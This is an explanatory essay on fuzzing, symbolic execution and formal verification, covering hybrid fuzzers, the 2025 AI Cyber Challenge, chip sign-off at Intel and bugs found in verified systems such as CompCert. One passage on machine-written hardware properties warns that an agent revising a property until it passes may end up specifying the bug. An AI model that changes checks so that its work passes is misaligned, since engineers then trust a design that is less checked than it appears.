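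Random testing draws inputs uniformly and takes 1 unit of time per test, but it often draws from a group it has already tested. Systematic testing picks a new group every time, in random order, and takes c units of time per test. With k groups, it needs c·k·x units of time on average to reach confidence x.

The time for random testing depends on the sizes of the groups, but it has an upper limit. If a group contains a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The group therefore adds at most p·e^(−pn) to the expected untested fraction. This is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). Adding up all k groups gives:

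```
expected untested fraction after n random tests  ≤  k / (e·n)
random testing reaches x no later than           n = k / (e·(1 − x))
systematic testing reaches x at                  n = c·k·x
```

Random testing is therefore expected to reach the target first whenever c exceeds 1/(e·x·(1 − x)). Böhme and Paul derive the same bound by a longer route. The number of groups cancels out, so the bound applies to programs of any size. At x = 0.9, the bound is about 4.09, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic tool that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test is expected to reach the target later.

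The systematic tool may still lose even if it takes less than 41 milliseconds per test. With many groups of equal size, it would have to take less than about 26 milliseconds to win. In Böhme and Paul's simulations for 99% confidence, systematic testing never won when it took more than 7 units of time per test, although the formula allows 37.

The model favors systematic testing in other ways too. Real tools do not know the true groups, so they test some repeatedly and miss others, and each new test tends to take more effort as the easy ones run out. The model also idealizes random testing. Nearly all random strings are invalid XML, for example, so one random test of an XML reader could "reach" 99.9% confidence just by showing that the reader rejects an invalid string. Böhme and Paul suggest having both methods generate only valid inputs. They also assume that a failing input fails every time.

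For security, the larger problem is that confidence is defined by the share of inputs on which the program works. A branch that needs one particular 32-bit value accounts for one input in 4.3 billion, so a tester can reach 99.9999% confidence without taking it, even though an attacker can supply that value. At 10 milliseconds per test, random testing would need about 16 months on average to hit the branch, so a solver that took an hour would be much faster.

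The comparison between random and systematic testing can therefore reverse when we count bugs instead of inputs. Böhme and Paul simulated a program with 1,000 groups, most of them tiny, and 20 bugs. Random testing found fewer than three of the bugs in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many bugs in the same time.

Coverage feedback changes the odds again by letting AFL build on earlier inputs instead of drawing each one afresh. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A random file passes all four checks about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer reaches a new edge with each correct byte and keeps that file. If it always works from its best file and changes one of the four bytes at random, it needs about 1,024 tests per byte, or 4,096 in all. If the program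 compares all four bytes in one operation, a partial match reaches no new edge, so the fuzzer again needs billions of tests.

Böhme and Paul propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. If the groups are equal in size and c is 5, it switches after random testing has covered 80% of them. On average, the hybrid never does worse than either method alone.

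### Driller calls a solver when AFL stalls

Driller applies a similar rule to AFL. Stephens and colleagues describe a program as a set of compartments separated by checks for specific values. AFL explores a compartment until it stops finding anything new. Driller then replays AFL's inputs in a symbolic executor, looks for branches that AFL has never taken, and uses a solver to find inputs that take them. Driller gives those inputs to AFL, which explores the next compartment.

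They gave each method up to 24 hours on each of 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge:

| Method | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

Driller crashed every program that either of the other methods did, and six that neither could. Still, the solver contributed modestly to the total. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver produced useful inputs for 13 of these, which led to nine more crashes.

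In those 13 programs, AFL alone found 28% of the edges that Driller eventually reached. The solver found another 15%, and AFL found the remaining 57% by building on the solver's inputs. One program required its first command to be the number 13980 or 809110, and AFL alone got stuck after 58 blocks. Driller crashed that program in about two and a quarter hours, after three rounds of solving.

The comparison slightly favored Driller, which could also use a shared pool of 64 processor nodes for symbolic execution. That pool stood idle when AFL ran alone, but more processors would probably not have helped AFL much with checks like these.

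### Making the solver cheaper, or replacing it

Later hybrid fuzzers reduced the computation needed for each symbolic run. *Fuzzing Symbolic Expressions* (Borzacchiello, Coppa and Demetrescu, 2021) describes two of them, QSYM and SymCC, and introduces a third approach.

QSYM runs alongside AFL instead of waiting for it to stall. The processor executes the program's ordinary operations directly, and QSYM tracks only the symbolic ones. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" or runs out of time on a branch, QSYM tries again with only that branch's negated condition, dropping the conditions before it. The new input may leave the path before it reaches that branch. This shortcut would be a serious error in a verifier, but a fuzzer needs only one quick test to try the input, which sometimes reaches new code anyway.

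SymCC makes the tracking faster by building the analysis into the program when it compiles the source code, so the compiled program collects constraints as it runs. QSYM instead adds its analysis to the machine code while the program runs.

Fuzzy-SAT, the third approach, replaces the solver. The input just run already satisfies all the earlier conditions, so a small change to the bytes that affect the target branch may be enough to flip it. Fuzzy-SAT tries constants copied from the condition, small ranges of values, and AFL-style mutations, and checks whether each result satisfies the whole formula.

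Borzacchiello and colleagues ran QSYM on 12 programs and collected about 16,000 queries. With ten seconds per query, Z3 found solutions to about 1,490. Fuzzy-SAT found solutions to about 1,530 and was 31 times faster on average. Fewer than 10% of the queries had a solution that either tool could find. SAGE's developers had similarly found that most of the solver's work went into proofs that produced no test. Fuzzy-SAT avoids this work because it does not try to prove that a query has no solution, so a solution may still exist when it fails to find one.

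They then measured how much this helped with finding bugs and reaching new code:

- Planted bugs: QSYM found about 2,257 bugs in a version of the Unix program `who` when it used Fuzzy-SAT, and 743 with Z3. On three other programs, the results were nearly the same with either solver.
- Coverage: a new hybrid fuzzer, Fuzzolic, combines Fuzzy-SAT with a faster way of collecting constraints. In eight-hour trials, it reached more code than AFL++, QSYM and another fuzzer on six of the 12 programs. On the network tool `tcpdump`, it analyzed 11,089 inputs at 1.8 seconds each, while QSYM analyzed 376 at 71 seconds each.
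- A counterexample: on `libpng`, an image library, QSYM with Z3 did best, because Z3 solved a few essential queries that defeated Fuzzy-SAT.

### Copying the answer from the program

Fuzzy-SAT solved 51% of its successful queries by copying a value straight from the comparison into the input. A fuzzer called REDQUEEN had already shown that this trick works without symbolic execution, because programs often compare input bytes directly with the value they expect. On the program that wanted 809110, it would work like this:

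1. Put distinctive bytes in the input, say "wxyz", and run the program.
2. Record the two sides of each comparison. One comparison has 2054781047 on one side and 809110 on the other.
3. Search the input for the first number. It is "wxyz" read as a 32-bit integer, with the bytes in reverse order.
4. Write 809110 over those four bytes, in the same order, and run the program again. It passes the check.

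AFL++ adopted the technique in a mode called CmpLog. Another fuzzing tool, laf-intel, splits multi-byte comparisons into single-byte steps, so that a fuzzer can solve them one byte at a time using ordinary coverage feedback. Together, these methods handle much of what Driller needed a solver for. The checks that Stephens and colleagues highlighted in their case study were mostly comparisons with fixed numbers, which a modern fuzzer could probably pass on its own.

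Copying fails when the program does more to the input before comparing it. If the program reads a number x and checks whether 7x + 3 equals 94, writing 94 into the input does not help, but a solver immediately finds that x is 13.

### What the finalists of 2025 relied on

The AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, used real open-source projects in C and Java, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of them planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined every system's code and the competition's records:

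| Team | How it looked for bugs | Points for failing inputs | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Fuzzers, language-model agents and symbolic execution | 79.6 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzers, with language models for selected tasks | 52.4 | 219.4 |
| Theori | Mainly language-model agents, with fuzzers | 54.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Many language-model strategies, with basic fuzzing | 52.3 | 153.7 |
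| Shellphish | Fuzzers and language-model agents | 47.8 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzers, with language models in a supporting role | 70.1 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzers, with language models suggesting likely bugs | 1.5 | 9.6 |

All seven teams ran fuzzers, and six used language models to write starting inputs for them. Four also used language models to get past branches where the fuzzer was stuck, which Driller had done with a solver. Only Team Atlanta used symbolic execution to generate inputs, with an engine based on SymCC for C and one of its own for Java. Even Shellphish, the group behind Driller and Mechanical Phish, did not include symbolic execution among its system's 53 components.

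Team Atlanta won easily, but its score is weak evidence for solvers. Its policy was to include any technique that found something the others missed, so symbolic execution was one of many. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability, since the systems in second and third place largely stopped scoring partway through. The points for failing inputs are a better measure of bug finding, and 42-b3yond-6ug came second on those using conventional fuzzing and program analysis. It finished sixth overall, largely because it lost most of its patch points to a software fault. However, the contest suited fuzzers, because the organizers supplied harnesses, the small programs that feed inputs to the code under test, and did not score the five projects that lacked them.

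### Language models as bug finders

Five finalists also had language-model agents that tried to write failing inputs themselves, using tools such as debuggers. In three of these systems, one agent worked out how to reach the suspect code and another worked out how to trigger the bug.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fuzzing Brain's system found 28 vulnerabilities during the competition, six of them previously unknown. The same month, Google said its AI-based bug hunter had found 20, according to a TechCrunch story that *OSS-CRS* (2026) cites.

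The numbers grew in 2026. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs it reported in 70 open-source codebases with AI assistance. Developers had merged fixes for 466, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. The total includes reports closed during review, so it overstates the number of real bugs. But some of the findings are of a kind that fuzzers usually miss. For example, one library accepted forged digital signatures. This doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes and memory errors wouldn't detect it.

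Language models also help fuzzers reach untested code by writing harnesses, though the fuzzer still does the searching. The Hacker News (2024) reported that AI-written harnesses for OSS-Fuzz had led to 26 vulnerabilities, including one that had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that in spring 2026 the team generated 472 harnesses for libraries used in the Chromium browser and filed 30 vulnerabilities.

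In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) of Google argue that fuzzing is still vital. They say that agents working alone often report bugs that aren't real, and that continuously scanning large projects with the best models costs more than most projects can afford. OSS-Fuzz has almost no false alarms because it reports failures that actually occurred. Kilian and Ingram were promoting OSS-Fuzz, but their point about false alarms also explains why the AI Cyber Challenge awarded points for failing inputs. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has passed memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects to an AI agent, CodeMender, which writes and tests a patch.

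### What is left for solvers

Solvers now do a much smaller share of this work than the Cyber Grand Challenge suggested they would. They are most useful for branches that depend on several pieces of input at once, or on arithmetic that a fuzzer cannot solve by copying values into the input. There may be few such branches, but the `libpng` result shows that a handful can determine how much of a program a fuzzer reaches. Nobody has shown how often a language model could pass the same branches with fewer resources, and the final scores of the AI Cyber Challenge are not enough to determine this.

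Research on combining the methods continues. *Code-Augur* (2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities with AI agents, cites a 2026 conference paper called "Agentic concolic execution". "Concolic" is the usual name for DART's mixture of concrete and symbolic values. Symbolic execution is also used to analyze malware, device firmware and network protocols. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of these uses, concludes that the technique's practicality depends on controlling its complexity, whether by analyzing less code, guiding the search or combining it with other methods such as fuzzing.

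## When do chip designers use formal tools to hunt bugs, and when to sign off a design?

Fuzzing suits software because programs run fast and developers can patch the bugs it misses. Chip designers have neither advantage. Until a chip is manufactured, they can only simulate it, and simulation is very slow. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, report that a typical simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion cycles a second. All of Intel's simulation before manufacture, run on a large server farm, therefore covered no more than a few minutes of one real processor's time.

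Engineers can't recompile a finished chip, so a serious bug may force a respin, in which the company corrects the design and manufactures it again. A respin adds millions of dollars and months of delay, according to *Verification In Crisis*, a Semiconductor Engineering article sponsored by Axiomise, which sells formal verification services. *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, puts the cost of fixing a bug at about $100 while engineers are designing a block and $10 million once the chips are back from the factory.

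Hardware is also easier to prove correct than most software. A circuit has finitely many states, so a complete proof is always possible in principle, and methods such as k-induction and IC3 sometimes produce one.

### The Pentium bug

In 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. Intel said that an error in a script had left five entries out of the lookup table the processor used for division. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the chip's circuitry and found that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, only five of which cause wrong answers.

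Intel considered the problem extremely minor, but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace the faulty chips. Its annual report, *1994* (1994), records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and write-offs.

Testing is poorly suited to finding such bugs. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, and a few bad table entries may affect very few of them. Biere and colleagues wrote in their 2003 survey that Intel had invested significantly in model checking, especially after the Pentium bug. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both of Intel, date the company's focus on formally verifying arithmetic to the bug. The first concerted effort, on the Pentium Pro, was essentially a one-off research project. By 2009, most Intel processors of the previous ten years had formally verified floating-point circuits.

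### Hunting bugs

An engineer gives a formal tool the design, checkers (properties that must always hold) and constraints that describe the inputs the rest of the chip can send. For each checker, the tool returns a full proof, a counterexample or a bounded proof, which covers a limited number of clock cycles after a reset. That number is the proof's depth.

An engineer who only wants to find bugs doesn't need exact constraints. If they are too loose, the tool raises false alarms, as it did in the Motorola trial, and the engineer adds the missing constraint and runs it again. If they are too tight, the tool misses some bugs, but the ones it finds are still real. The depth of the proof hardly matters either. Kim and colleagues say that users have traditionally ignored bounded proofs, especially when hunting bugs, and that commercial tools encourage this by labeling such proofs "inconclusive"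 or "explored".

The engineer can also choose where the search starts. A search from reset covers every possible run one cycle at a time, and the computation required grows roughly exponentially with depth. Suppose a simulation has run for 10,000 cycles and nearly filled a queue. A formal search from that state might find a failure at cycle 10,015, far deeper than any search from reset could go. If it finds nothing in 20 cycles, that result covers only the 20 cycles after that state, not the other ways of filling the queue. The trade site SemiWiki describes a Cadence tool that hunts for bugs well beyond the depth at which exhaustive proof is practical.

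A bug hunt with formal tools has no natural end. Teams could stop when new bugs become rare, since they already track the bug rate when deciding whether they have simulated a design enough. But a falling rate could mean either that few bugs are left or that the search keeps re-examining the same parts of the design's behavior.

### How deep is deep enough?

Sign-off is a commitment that the design is ready to manufacture, so it requires much more care than bug hunting. *The Process and Proof for Formal Sign-off*, by Tripathi, Saxena and colleagues, reduces it to three questions: whether the list of checkers is complete, whether the constraints accidentally rule out inputs the chip will receive, and whether every checker has reached the depth it needs.

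A full proof settles the last question, but teams rarely get one for "end-to-end" checkers, which compare everything a block outputs with what it should output. Without a full proof, the team has to argue that a bounded proof goes deep enough.

Kim and colleagues, who worked at Samsung and the verification company Oski Technology, give an example from OpenSPARC T1, an open-source processor from Sun Microsystems. The block is a crossbar, which carries requests from eight processor cores to the cache and other units. It has about 22,000 lines of code and more than 30,000 one-bit storage elements. The hardest checker requires the data that leaves the crossbar to match the data that entered it. They estimated the necessary depth as follows:

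1. Latency: they asked the tool for the shortest run in which any data comes out. It takes 4 cycles, or 5 if the request consists of two packets.
2. Storage: each destination can have up to 18 requests waiting. A bug might affect only the last slot, and filling that slot takes 17 more requests, which makes 21 cycles.
3. Corner cases: the shortest run that also includes two-packet requests and stalls takes 23 cycles. They added one for safety, making 24.
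4. Coverage: they checked how much of the circuit can be active within a given depth. By cycle 21, every signal they measured could switch, so 24 looked sufficient.
5. Earlier failures: while developing the checkers, a team records the depth of each counterexample. If failures cluster around one depth and none appear for several cycles beyond it, this supports the estimate.
6. Safety nets: simulation and searches from deep states continue. If either finds a bug that the formal search should have caught, the estimate was wrong.

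The tool could not reach 24 cycles. It reached 13 in about two and a half hours but failed to reach 14 in eight hours, and Kim and colleagues estimated that 24 would take 991 days. They therefore narrowed the design's data buses, which let the tool reach 16 cycles. Each queue also has two counters that record where to read and write next. Both normally start at zero, so the crossbar uses the last slot only after it has used all the others. Kim and colleagues let the counters start at any value, as long as the two were equal, so a run could begin at the last slot. This change could cause false alarms, but it could not hide a real bug because the counters could still start at zero. The necessary depth fell to 9 cycles, which the tool covered in 149 seconds.

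The solver's result for those cycles is exact, but the team relies on engineering judgment to decide that they are enough, in effect estimating the completeness threshold instead of computing it. Kim and colleagues concede that many of their steps are subjective, and they once had to redo an estimate after a simulation revealed a condition they had overlooked. *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification* describes another project in which the analysis required greater depths than had previously been considered sufficient.

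Coverage alone can also mislead. In part of a second design, an on-chip network, Kim and colleagues reached 100% coverage at 20 cycles, but the deepest corner case they had listed took 29 cycles to reach. They proved the absence of deadlock there to a depth of 31 cycles. Reaching a line of code also doesn't show that any checker would detect a mistake in it.

For this reason, Tripathi and colleagues also recommend planting bugs to see whether the checkers catch them. At a 2015 design conference, they invited visitors to plant bugs in a crossbar that Oski had prepared, and reported that its checkers caught them. Their conclusion that formal sign-off can guarantee "zero bugs in a design" goes too far, because visitors plant only the bugs they think of, and a checker cannot catch a mistake if its author misread the specification in the same way as the designer.

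### Intel replaces testing with proof

Intel used formal verification as the main method of checking the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out calculations. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which a processor breaks its instructions. Engineers still simulated the cluster early in the project and did some stress testing. But they dropped coverage-driven testing, normally the main method, in which engineers list interesting scenarios and run random inputs until most of them have occurred.

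The team mainly used symbolic simulation, which is similar to symbolic execution but runs a circuit instead of a program. Each wire carries a formula, stored as a BDD, so a single run covers all inputs. For each microinstruction, the team proved a statement of this form:

```
constraints   imply   result = spec(operation, source data)
```

To stop the BDDs from growing too large, the tool can replace a signal's value with "unknown". If the result is still correct, it is correct for every value of that signal. Most microinstructions needed little more than this, but for multiplication and division the engineers had to split the proof into stages. They also had to find about 800 facts about the circuit's internal state that hold on every cycle. The tool automatically turned the team's assumptions about the rest of the chip into checks that ran during full-chip simulations, and these checks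 exposed many assumptions that needed correcting.

The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any time. Kaivola and colleagues say this was comparable to a typical testing team for a cluster, or slightly larger. They list five bugs that the formal work missed:

| Bug | Where it surfaced | Why the team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event signaled for negative infinity | Silicon | The specification allowed any behavior in this case |
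| One of two simultaneous updates lost | Silicon | The team had not yet verified this logic |
| Wrong type of fault reported | Silicon | The cluster followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| Precision flag wrongly raised | Full-chip testing | The design and specification both missed an intended change |
| Reading a constant corrupted a later comparison | Full-chip testing | The team had not yet verified this logic |

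Three bugs reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster in the processor, and Intel fixed them before the design reached production quality. None of the five was due to a false proof. The team had used an incorrect specification for three and had not finished the relevant proofs in time for the other two.

This is strong evidence against the claim that verification engines are useful only for finding bugs. Intel could drop most of its usual testing of the cluster because the proofs covered every input. Finding bugs, however many, would not have justified that. However, Intel's engineers were assessing their own work and did not publish bug counts for the other clusters. Execution units are also unusually well suited to symbolic simulation, and the team could reuse methods and code from earlier processors. Bar Kama and Kaivola report that symbolic simulation was still Intel's main formal method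 for the execution cluster in 2021, when a new use of it also revealed previously unknown potential data leaks.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof often looks like a poor investment. If a team tests a design thoroughly before adding formal verification, testing will already have found most of the bugs. Only a thorough and expensive formal effort will reach the few that remain in obscure corners. Verifying part of a block doesn't save much testing either, because engineers rely on tests of known scenarios to also hit, by chance, scenarios they haven't thought of. Proof therefore makes most sense when it replaces testing for a whole block. They mention one exception, bounded model checking, which Intel had used very successfully to hunt bugs in targeted areas.

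The Core i7 team used its proofs both to hunt bugs and to sign off the design. It reran a selection of them every night as the design changed, and these runs caught most of the design errors the team found.

### How common is each use?

Most industry figures come from a survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells formal verification tools. According to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), Wilson ran the survey, but Siemens wrote the questions and analyzed the answers. To reduce bias, Siemens did not use its own customer list to find participants.

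SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that engineers used formal property checking, in which they write their own properties, on 35% of chip designs and automatic formal checks on 32%. These figures appear to come from the 2022 survey. The Axiomise article reports that about half of designs with more than 10 million logic gates used property checking. *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (Murphy, 2024), which draws on a discussion with Axiomise's chief executive, attributes about half of reported formal use to packaged "apps" that run standard checks. None of these figures separates bug hunting from sign-off, so they don't show which is more common.

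The survey also measures first-silicon success, meaning that a chip needs no respin before production. The rate was historically about 30%, then fell to 24% and, in 2024, to 14%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at 5%. The 14% and 5% figures are the most comparable because Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024. The 2026 sample included 320 people working on these chips, and the study notes particularly strong participation from projects on processors and AI accelerators.

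Siemens says the survey does not establish what caused the fall. The fall doesn't show that formal verification has stopped working, and it doesn't support Axiomise's claim that timely use of formal methods could have "entirely avoided" respins caused by logic errors. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a rival toolmaker, said that the 2024 survey linked 70% of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification, and that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A proof against an outdated specification would not have caught such errors. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that a chip can pass all its formal checks and still fail because of how its hardware and software interact.

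### Open processors and machine-written properties

Outsiders can check formal work more easily on open processors, many of which use the free RISC-V instruction set. Murphy reports that Axiomise's tool found more than 70 deadlocks in zeroriscy, a previously verified RISC-V core, and a bug in version 2.2 of the RISC-V specification.

Other projects aim for proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes the first comprehensive verification of a RISC-V processor of its type, which has built-in protection against memory errors. The specification was an official description of the instruction set, written in a language called Sail. The researchers translated this description automatically into a form that hardware tools can read.

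In *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026), AI agents tried to prove large hardware designs correct. They found a bug in PicoRV32, an open RISC-V core, when they could not prove that its FENCE instruction leaves the registers unchanged. FENCE contains a reserved field that processors must ignore, but PicoRV32 treated the field as a register number and set that register to zero. The agents' own models also contained mistakes. A million quick tests exposed four in their model of a multiply-add instruction before they started the proof.

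Language models can also write the properties. This would help because engineers currently have to piece together requirements from text, tables, diagrams and timing descriptions, then express them in precise logic (*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, 2026). In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) built an agent that writes properties and revises them for up to three rounds using feedback from a formal tool. On a benchmark, 93.7% of its properties had valid syntax and 82.0% were functionally correct. That might be good enough for bug hunting, where an engineer can dismiss a false alarm. A wrong property that passes is more dangerous at sign-off, because it makes the design look better checked than it is.

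Feedback from the tool adds a further risk, because a correct property will fail if the design has a bug, and an agent that keeps revising the property until it passes may end up specifying the bug. The system in *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026) writes properties for parts of a design that existing properties don't cover, and has an "expert agent" check the difficult cases against the design's intent. An independent specification gives better protection. The agents could detect PicoRV32's mistake because they compared the core with the Sail description of RISC-V rather than with properties derived from the core's own code.

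## Why do counterexamples pay off more reliably than proofs?

Intel used proofs to replace most of the testing of one part of a processor. Few software teams have managed anything similar, but many have found bugs with the same kinds of verification engine. This difference has several explanations, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

### One failing input is enough

A claim that a program is correct covers every input, so a single failing input refutes it. Complexity theory makes this asymmetry precise. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. "Can this circuit fail within k steps?" is in NP because a failing run is such a certificate. "Is this circuit safe for k steps?" is in co-NP because the same run certifies the "no". If NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe,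 then in any proof system some safe circuits have only very long proofs.

For example, a formula can state that ten pigeons sit in ten holes and no two share a hole. A list of each pigeon's hole is a short certificate that the formula is satisfiable. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, the formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but the proofs that clause learning produces for such formulas grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

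This explains less than it seems to, because the two classes describe how hard it is to check an answer, whereas a solver has to find one. A method that always found existing failures quickly would also settle the safe cases quickly, because finding nothing within the time limit would prove that no failure exists.

The theory also describes the worst case, which engineers may rarely meet. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites an experiment that ran a decade of winning SAT solvers on the same machine. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems and the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds, although SAT's theoretical difficulty hadn't changed. The "no" answers aren't always harder in practice, either. Intel's Thunder took about as long to show that a circuit was safe for 27 steps as to find its failure at step 28.

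The asymmetry is starker for programs with loops and unlimited memory. Running such a program on every possible input, for longer and longer, will eventually expose any crash it can have, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program. This limit, too, concerns all programs taken together, and a team that wants a proof can write its program to make one feasible.

One counterexample is enough, but the argument also holds only if one exists and is not too rare to find. Search therefore becomes less productive as a program improves, and it finds nothing in a correct program.

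### A failure can be rerun

When a solver reports a failing input, an engineer can run the real program on it. If the program works, the model or the tool is wrong. Motorola's designers exposed 12 false alarms in a similar way. A proof gives the engineer nothing to run, and a mistaken proof looks the same as a correct one.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for such mistakes. They studied three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when servers crash or messages get lost. They found 16 bugs:

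| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on assumptions about its behavior that were false. Verdi, for instance, saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make servers crash or hang.

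Two bugs in IronFleet's tools together made the verifier useless. The build program checked the verifier's output for errors but stopped reading after the summary line, so it missed a later crash message from the prover. The prover in IronFleet's download always crashed because it came with incompatible libraries. As a result, the build program approved everything, including programs that asserted "false".

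IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that discards duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include that requirement.

The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the servers agree. By contrast, developers of four widely used unverified systems had received reports of 12 protocol bugs in a year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have had far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the useful comparison is with other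 techniques given the same resources. Protocol bugs made up about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. The proofs seem to have worked where they were applied, but most of the reported bugs in the unverified systems were elsewhere.

Better tools can prevent some of these errors. SAT competitions already require a certificate for each proof, and the same requirement in IronFleet's build program would have revealed that the prover had crashed. Testing can catch errors that certificates cannot, such as a wrong specification or a wrong model of the disk. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test the edges of verified systems detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

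Rerunning a failure catches only errors that cause false alarms. If a model leaves out the behavior that triggers a bug, a search will miss the bug just as a proof would. But a bug hunter doesn't usually treat finding nothing as a guarantee.

### Half a search and half a proof

A bug hunt still yields bugs if it is abandoned partway, whereas a proof may be worth little until it is finished. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers spent about two person-years designing and writing it, another 11 proving it correct, and nine more on their proof tools. If they had given up halfway through the proof, they would not have had a theorem showing that the kernel is correct.

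But proofs can be divided up. Facebook's INFER looks only for null-pointer errors and resource leaks. It analyzes a code change in less than ten minutes, and developers must deal with what it finds before they can submit the change. Amazon is verifying its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps different cloud customers' virtual machines apart on the same computer, in stages. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, which cover the core operations for managing virtual machines but not yet, for example, the management of some hardware devices.

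A partial proof is most valuable when the unproved part can't undermine it. An attacker will try the operations that the proof doesn't cover, so proving nine operations out of ten may provide much less than nine tenths of the security.

### A crash is a cheap specification

A fuzzer can run with no specification beyond "the program should not crash". Proving that property can take years, and a program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. Specifying everything a program should do is also hard. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can state concisely what it means for a microkernel to be correct.

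A narrow property is worth proving if somebody needs it. All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), an interview with an Amazon scientist, gives the examples of a system always encrypting stored data and never logging credentials. Each property takes one sentence to state, and a company would pay to know that it always holds. Some full specifications are also short. A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces does what the source code says, and researchers have proved this for a compiler and then tested that compiler with random inputs to look for bugs.

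### The compiler that random testing could not break

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Yang and colleagues compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug. The difficult part was generating programs with only one correct output, because the C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of mistake undefined. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

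One of the 11 was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy had proved correct with an interactive proof tool. Csmith found bugs there too, including this function, which should always return 1:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because CompCert did not treat the comparison as signed. This bug and five like it were in the part of the compiler that reads the source code, called the front end, which the proof did not cover. Csmith also exposed a mistake in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

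Csmith found bugs in the middle stage, which optimizes programs, of every compiler tested except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested that Yang and colleagues could not get to produce code that silently gave wrong answers, after about six years of processor time.

CompCert optimizes less than GCC and LLVM, which may have left fewer places for bugs, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. With optimization switched off, Csmith could still trigger four bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM. The effort and the loss of speed were also reasonable. Fisher and colleagues put the compiler and its proof at three person-years, and the compiled code ran 12% slower than GCC's at a common optimization setting.

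After the first bug reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of CompCert's front end, but random tests remained useful to the developers. According to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, evidently from a CompCert developer, Csmith later found missing cases that made new versions stop with an internal error. The proof doesn't rule out such errors, because it guarantees only that any code the compiler produces is correct.

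### Attacking a verified helicopter

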